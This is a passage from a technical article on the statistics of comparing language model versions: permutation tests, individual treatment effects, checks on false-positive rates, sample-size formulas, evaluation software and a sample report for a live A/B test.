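Caughey and colleagues applied the method to 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who were not. They concluded with 90% confidence that exposure increases chromosome damage in at least 15 of the 40. This conclusion assumes that exposure was as good as random after matching.

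The original method can be too conservative because it allows for the possibility that all the harmed users are in the new arm. In *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*, Chen and Li (2024) draw conclusions about each arm separately and then combine them. In the example, the same p-values show that at least two of the six users in the new arm were harmed.

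The choice of rank statistic also matters. Stephenson's statistic gives extra weight to the highest ranks, which helps to detect a few large harms. But trying several statistics and reporting the best result inflates the false-positive rate. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the largest of several standardised statistics and accounts for that choice in the p-value. In a study of teacher training, this test suggested that about half of the trained teachers benefited, while a poorly chosen single statistic suggested that only a small minority did.

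Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, use the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting limits become at least as tight in large samples as the best bounds the two distributions allow.

### What repeated runs add

With shared prompts, the analyst sees both versions' answers to each prompt. Counting the prompts that got worse isn't enough to test for harm, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave their main model identical inputs ten times and found that its action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

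For a pass-or-fail prompt, let δ be the change in the probability of success. The chance that one answer from each version disagrees is

(average of the two versions' rates of disagreement with themselves) + δ².

If the probability of success rises from 50% in the old version to 60% in the new one, two runs of the old version differ in outcome 50% of the time and two runs of the new version 48% of the time, for an average of 49%. A run of the old version and a run of the new version differ 50% of the time. The ten-point change therefore raises the rate of differing outcomes by only one point, so a count of changed answers is a poor measure of harm.

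Repeated runs let the analyst estimate δ for each prompt, but detecting a change from 50% to 60% on a single prompt with 80% power takes nearly 400 runs per version.

Testing whether any prompt changed takes much less data. The analyst averages the squared differences in success rates over all prompts, then reshuffles each prompt's answers between the two versions. Gains and losses both increase this statistic, so they can't cancel. Suppose the old version succeeds 50% of the time on each of 200 prompts, and the new version's rate is ten percentage points higher or lower on each. With 20 runs per prompt on each version, the test would detect the changes about 95% of the time. With one run, it would never detect them, because swapping two answers leaves their squared difference the same.

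### Should the average decide?

A strict no-harm rule would block most improvements. Mitra and Mahmud cite a toxicity-detection study by Ma and colleagues, in which 87.9% of the model updates that improved accuracy also made some previously correct predictions wrong. Eight of Mitra and Mahmud's own nine comparisons had newly broken answers. An experiment can estimate the average effect but often can only bound the share harmed. The average is also a reasonable summary for someone who sends hundreds of varied requests, because their gains can offset their losses.

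This last argument fails when some people gain and others lose. A user whose medical questions the chatbot now refuses doesn't benefit when another user gets better code. According to Du and Li, Heckman and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that the distribution of effects matters most when people cannot transfer their gains to others. The average can even rise when most users are worse off. If 40% of users gain 2 points and 60% lose 1 point, the average gain is 0.2 points. *What's the Harm?* argues that a change with zero average effect cannot be called harmless, since it may still hurt many people.

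A sensible compromise is to keep the average as the main criterion, with task weights chosen in advance, and set a maximum acceptable loss for each important group. The company would launch the new version only if the confidence intervals rule out losses above these limits; a non-significant result is not enough. In the safety example, answers to general questions improved by 8 points, but an interval corrected for four groups runs from about −8 to +24 points, so it cannot rule out a loss of 5 points. Rare, severe failures still need a separate check.

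If the company can reliably tell dangerous requests from other requests, it could send the dangerous ones to the new version and the rest to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which prompts an update would break, so that the old model could answer them. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same answer improved the predictions more often for harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best for every task or every update, so a company would have to test the routing again for each new version.

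## Checking the error rate, planning the sample and reporting

A faulty comparison method can pass the checks analysts usually run on its error rate. They try the method where they know there is no real difference, either by comparing a version with itself (an A/A test) or by shuffling the version labels on real results. The method passes if it finds a difference about 5% of the time. Both checks remove the varying effects that cause many of the false positives described so far.

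### What same-version tests and label shuffling miss

Suppose the company repeats its 10% rollout with the old version in both arms. Both arms then have the same variance, so the ordinary permutation test rejects 5% of the time. The test rejects about 25% of the time when one arm gets the new version and its average effect is zero.

Label shuffling is even less informative about a permutation test. The shuffled labelling is a random pick from the relabellings that the test itself uses, so a correctly programmed test rejects at most 5% of the time on any data set. The check can therefore detect only programming errors.

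The table compares both checks with recentred resampling, which the next part describes. The three faulty tests come from earlier examples.

| Faulty test | True false-positive rate | Same version twice | Shuffled labels | Recentred resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test in the 10% rollout | 25% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Prompt-level test with 20 task types of 50 prompts | 42% | 5% | 5% | about 40% |
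| Request-level test when each user sends 20 requests | 45% | 45% | 5% | 45% |

The same-version test catches the last fault because requests from one user are correlated whichever version the user has. It misses the fault with task types because those differences are correlated only if the new version helps some types more than others. Shuffling whole users instead of individual requests would also expose the last fault.

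Same-version tests are still worth running because they can reveal broken randomization, logging errors and a wrong choice of independent unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test comparing two samples from the same model. The method it adapts also used positive controls, which are known changes that a working test should detect.

*Measured or Real?* used both kinds of check. Its method puts simultaneous intervals around the gaps between models, with and without solved examples in the prompt. For the shuffling check, the researchers randomly reassigned the models' scores within each question, which makes every true gap zero. They did this 200 times per benchmark and counted how often at least one interval excluded zero.

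| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models | Shuffles with a false difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 15 | 105 | 6.5% |
| HellaSwag | 11 | 55 | 6.0% |
| MMLU | 11 | 55 | 7.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 11 | 55 | 5.0% |

This check is more useful here than for a permutation test, because these intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. The results show that the approximation and the correction for many comparisons work reasonably well on real questions. But with only 200 shuffles per benchmark, the measured rates are imprecise, and a rate of 7% has a 95% interval from about 4% to 11%. The four benchmarks together gave 49 false results in 800 shuffles, or 6.1%, which is consistent with 5% but also with a slightly higher rate.

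The check doesn't cover models that are better at some subjects and worse at others, because shuffling each question separately breaks up any such pattern. Like the random sign flips described earlier, the shuffling also hides the effect of rare, large losses. With 2,365 questions per benchmark, the subject pattern is probably the bigger concern.

In the same-version test, the researchers split each model's 16 prompt variants into two halves and compared the model with itself. When they averaged the results with and without solved examples, they found a false winner in 18.7% of 9,600 splits. Requiring a significant result in the same direction both with and without the examples reduced this to 3.6%. Adding more questions would not solve the problem, because the two halves use different prompts. A company that tests its old and new versions with different instructions runs the same risk.

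### A check that keeps the varying effects

A better check makes the average effect zero and leaves everything else in the data alone. For a live test:

1. Subtract each arm's mean from its outcomes. Both arms now have a mean of zero, but each keeps its own spread and shape.
2. Draw users with replacement from each recentred arm, keeping the original arm sizes. If users send several requests or belong to teams, draw the whole user or team.
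3. Run the planned test on the simulated experiment, including all its reshuffles.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 2,000 times and count the rejections.

For shared prompts, the analyst subtracts the mean difference from every prompt's difference, then draws whole prompts or whole task types.

If the true rate is 5%, the simulation error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so a result between 4% and 6% is no cause for concern. In the 10% rollout, the ordinary test would reject in about 500 of the 2,000 runs and the studentised test in about 100.

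Pass-or-fail results need a different first step, because subtracting a mean turns zeros and ones into fractions. If each version answers each prompt once, the analyst can keep the share of prompts on which the versions disagree and make each version equally likely to be the one that passes.

*Assessing Inference Methods* (2019) describes a similar simulation for regressions. The analyst chooses an error distribution and coefficients that satisfy the null hypothesis, simulates new outcomes and counts rejections. The rejection rate can change if the chosen errors have unequal variances, correlations or heavier tails. Resampling real outcomes avoids having to choose an error distribution.

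Some AI researchers already check their error rate on data from which they have removed only the effect they are testing. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests for interactions between factors in audits of language models. It checks this test on data sets built from a model's real answers, with the interactions removed but the separate effects of the factors left in. Across 12 settings with 200 data sets each, the share of data sets with at least one false positive ranged from 3.5% to 9.0%. Only the 9.0% result had a 95% interval that excluded 5%, and one such result out of 12 is not surprising.

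### Failures that are not in the data

Recentred resampling cannot reveal false positives caused by rare outcomes that are missing from the sample. In the earlier example of a safety change with rare, large losses, 36% of samples of 50 prompts contain no large loss. Every prompt in those samples shows the same small gain, so every recentred difference is zero and the simulated test never rejects. Recentred resampling therefore estimates a false-positive rate of 0% in exactly the samples where the real test gives a false positive. If the sample contains one large loss, the estimate is 36%, which is correct.

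An analyst can stress the test by adding invented failures of a kind the sample may have missed, for example by giving 2% of prompts the worst possible loss before recentring. A kind of failure that is absent from 50 random prompts could still affect up to 5.8% of all prompts, at 95% confidence. With 300 prompts, the limit is 1%.

Recentring also hides bias in the scorer. Suppose an AI judge, a language model that grades answers, prefers long answers and the new version writes longer ones. Recentring subtracts this bias along with the real effect. A same-version test doesn't reveal the bias either, because it compares answers of similar length and the bias cancels out. Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) produced false positives even when the judge agreed closely with human graders. For most measures of agreement on rating scales, the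 risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect".

Arawjo's correction uses human grades for a random sample of answers to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human grades. Arawjo notes that other researchers have applied the same kind of correction to a paired permutation test.

### Methods for small evaluations

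Many AI evaluations have fewer than 100 questions, which can be too few for the usual large-sample intervals based on the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these intervals in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 sets of pass-or-fail results for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 data sets.

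Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also inaccurate. If a model gets every question right, both kinds of interval shrink to a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, was much more accurate.

For comparing two models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution for the accuracies. These intervals did well in all their simulations, but the main simulations favoured them by drawing the accuracies from the same distribution as the prior. In that case, an exactly computed Bayesian interval is guaranteed to have the right average coverage. With other distributions, the intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

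Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals from Fisher's exact test, the permutation test for pass-or-fail results in two separate groups. These intervals always had at least the stated coverage but tended to be too wide, especially in small samples.

Arawjo compared more methods on evaluations with 15 to 100 items. On pass-or-fail results for shared prompts, none of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Bonett and Price's interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and was much faster to compute. Bonett and Price's method adds one to the wins, one to the losses and two to the number of prompts. If the new version wins 10 prompts out of 100 and loses 2, the estimated gain is (11 − 3)/102, or 7.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 14.9 points.

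With several hundred prompts, the choice of test matters less. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated pass-or-fail results for two equally accurate models on 500 shared prompts. The study compared an exact binomial test, a paired bootstrap and three versions of McNemar's test in five settings, with 1,500 trials in each. All the false-positive rates were within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. With a sample size meant to give 80% power, the exact test had a median power of 76%, compared with 79% for the bootstrap and the standard McNemar test.

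Kotawala lists the exact test as a test of the sharp null. As explained earlier, it is also exact for the average null when the prompts are independent and each version gives one pass-or-fail answer per prompt. The simulation therefore supports using any of these tests for the average null, but only with data of this kind.

Kotawala also asked whether public leaderboards have enough questions to support their rankings. A gap counts as resolved if the benchmark is large enough to detect a true gap of that size 80% of the time. This requires the observed gap to be at least 2.8 standard errors, rather than the usual 1.96.

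On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between five models were unresolved. These included all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and none of the 23 with gaps above 5 points. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were unresolved. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters.

The comparison between the models ranked fourth and fifth shows why. They differed by 6.6 points, which would take only 432 questions to detect if the questions were independent. But the gap varied so much between subjects that the requirement rose to 13,621 questions. That figure assumes about 860 questions per subject, so it amounts to testing about 16 subjects instead of 14. Adding questions on the same 14 subjects would help very little.

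### How many users a live test needs

For a live test with a share p of users on the new version, the number of users needed to detect an average gain Δ is

N = 7.85 × [s_new²/p + s_old²/(1 − p)] / Δ².

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values, and gives 80% power for a two-sided 5% test. *A Primer on Power and Sample Size Calculations for Randomization Inference* (Hauser and Olivares, 2025) shows that this kind of formula is valid for the studentised permutation test in large samples, but not generally for the ordinary one.

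In their example, a third of users get the new version, the outcome variance is 0.7 under the new version and 1.1 under the old, and the gain is 0.5. For a one-sided test, the usual formula gives 93 users, but the ordinary permutation test needs 103. It needs more because the old version has both the larger arm and the larger variance, which makes reshuffling overstate the uncertainty.

The studentised test needs about 32,300 users to detect a gain of 0.1 points in the 10% rollout with the more variable new version. The ordinary test would reach the same power with about 16,500, but only because it rejects the null hypothesis too easily.

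The next table shows how the split affects the studentised test when the standard deviation is 2 for the new version and 1 for the old.

| Share on the new version | Total users needed | Users on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32,300 | 3,230 |
| 25% | 13,600 | 3,400 |
| 50% | 7,850 | 3,920 |
| 67% | 7,060 | 4,710 |

An equal split between the two versions needs about a quarter as many users in total as a 10% rollout. It also means that the ordinary test of the mean keeps its error rate in large samples, so a company that is not sure its software studentises correctly should split users equally. The most efficient split is in proportion to the standard deviations, but here it reduces the total by only another 10%. If the company mainly wants to limit how many people receive the new version, and has plenty of users on the old one, a small rollout with a studentised test is a reasonable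 choice.

The company can estimate s_old from past data, but it may have to guess s_new. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for old scores and 0.5 for individual effects. If the effects are unrelated to the old scores, the variance of the new scores is 1.25, and a test with equal arms needs about 3,500 users to detect a gain of 0.1. If users with high old scores gain most, the variance could be as high as 2.25, and the test would need about 5,100 users. A small pilot can narrow this range.

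Hauser and Olivares assume that the users are a sample from a wider population. If the conclusion is only about the users in the test, the formula is conservative for a target power of 80%, because the true variance is smaller than the one the formula uses.

### How many prompts an evaluation needs

For shared prompts, the formula is N = 7.85 × Var(d) / Δ², where d is the difference between the versions' average scores on one prompt. More answers per prompt reduce response noise but not the variation in effects across prompts. Suppose the effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, the noise in the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the company wants to detect a gain of 0.05.

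| Answers per prompt from each version | Var(d) | Prompts needed | Total answers from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 911 | 911 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 283 | 1,415 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 157 | 3,925 |
| No limit | 0.04 | 126 | – |

One answer per prompt is cheapest if prompts cost nothing to write, but five may be better if experts have to write them. At least 126 prompts are needed, however many answers are collected for each.

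The number of task types imposes a similar limit. With 50 prompts per type and the same variation as in the earlier example, detecting an average gain of 0.05 across all task types would take about 95 types.

Sample-size calculators for separate groups can give the wrong number when both models answer the same prompts. Kotawala considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose results have a correlation of 0.3. Comparing them requires 1,028 shared prompts. Three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala compared give 736 per group, and a user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the pairing gets 515. That number is too small because it is based on the variance of one model's results instead of the variance of the difference between the two models' results.

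Simulation avoids such errors when earlier data are available. The analyst recentres the data as before, adds the target gain to every outcome in the new arm, and calculates how often the planned test rejects. This rejection rate is the power, and it accounts for unequal variances, skewed outcomes and clusters.

### What current software does

Two of the evaluation tools described earlier include permutation tests, but their papers do not describe a studentised statistic. *evalci* flips the signs of per-prompt differences when both models answer the same prompts, and shuffles labels when they do not. *Spark-LLM-Eval* swaps the two models' labels within each prompt and recomputes the difference in the chosen metric.

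Studentising does not change the p-value for an average difference on shared prompts. It matters for the label-shuffling test in *evalci* if the arms differ in size and variance, and it may matter in *Spark-LLM-Eval* for metrics that are not simple averages over prompts, such as the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error rate.

*evalci* pairs its permutation p-value with a bootstrap interval, so the two can disagree about whether zero is a plausible effect. It also provides cluster bootstrap intervals but does not describe a permutation test that flips whole clusters. An analyst can run such a test by replacing the prompts with one row per cluster, if every cluster should count equally.

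The paper on *evalci* also describes how its author checked the code by comparing its results with those of other programs or with full enumeration, and checked the bootstrap intervals by simulating 200 data sets. These checks can show that the software calculates a test correctly, but not that the test suits a company's data.

Arawjo's package, *evalstats*, chooses a method automatically. When both versions get the same prompts, it uses a version of McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for graded ones. The Wilcoxon test tests the mean only if the differences are symmetric, so its p-value may not match the interval for the mean. Arawjo has not yet validated the package's intervals for separate groups, which a live A/B test would need. Hauser and Olivares point to *RATest*, an R package, for permutation tests of the difference in means.

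An analyst can check whether a program studentises by entering the task times from the earlier example: 8 and 30 minutes for the new version, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 for the old. A two-sided p-value near 0.07 indicates that the program uses the plain difference in means, while a value near 0.20 indicates that it studentises with separate variances.

### A model report

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, including how many versions the company compared. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level without a correction gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. Bonferroni's correction reduced this to 4.2%.

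For an offline evaluation, the report should also give the number of prompts, task types and answers per prompt, and how many prompts improved or got worse. The example below is for an invented live test of a work assistant.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new version change the average number of tasks that users complete in two weeks? The conclusion is about current and similar future users. |
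| Unit | The user. Each user counts once, and users who complete no tasks count as zero. |
| Design | We randomly assigned 8,000 users, 4,000 to each version. We planned for 80% power to detect a gain of 0.10 tasks. |
| Comparisons | One new version and one main outcome, both chosen before the test. |
| Outcomes | New version: mean 6.12, standard deviation 2.0. Old version: mean 6.00, standard deviation 1.0. |
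| Statistic | Difference in means divided by the unequal-variance standard error, recomputed after every reshuffle. The difference is 0.12 and t = 3.39. |
| Shuffles and p-value | 9,999 random reshuffles of users. Six gave a value of t at least as far from zero, so the two-sided p = 7/10,000 = 0.0007. |
| Interval | The 95% interval for the average gain, from the same studentised test, is 0.05 to 0.19 tasks. |
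| Check | We recentred both arms, resampled users and ran the full test 2,000 times. It rejected 104 times, or 5.2%, with a simulation error of 0.5 points. |
| Varying effects | The difference in spread implies that individual effects have a standard deviation of at least 1 task. Some users may be worse off, and we report results for the groups we chose in advance separately. |
| Limits | A failure that affects fewer than about 1 in 1,300 users could be missing from the new arm, and the check would not reveal it. |
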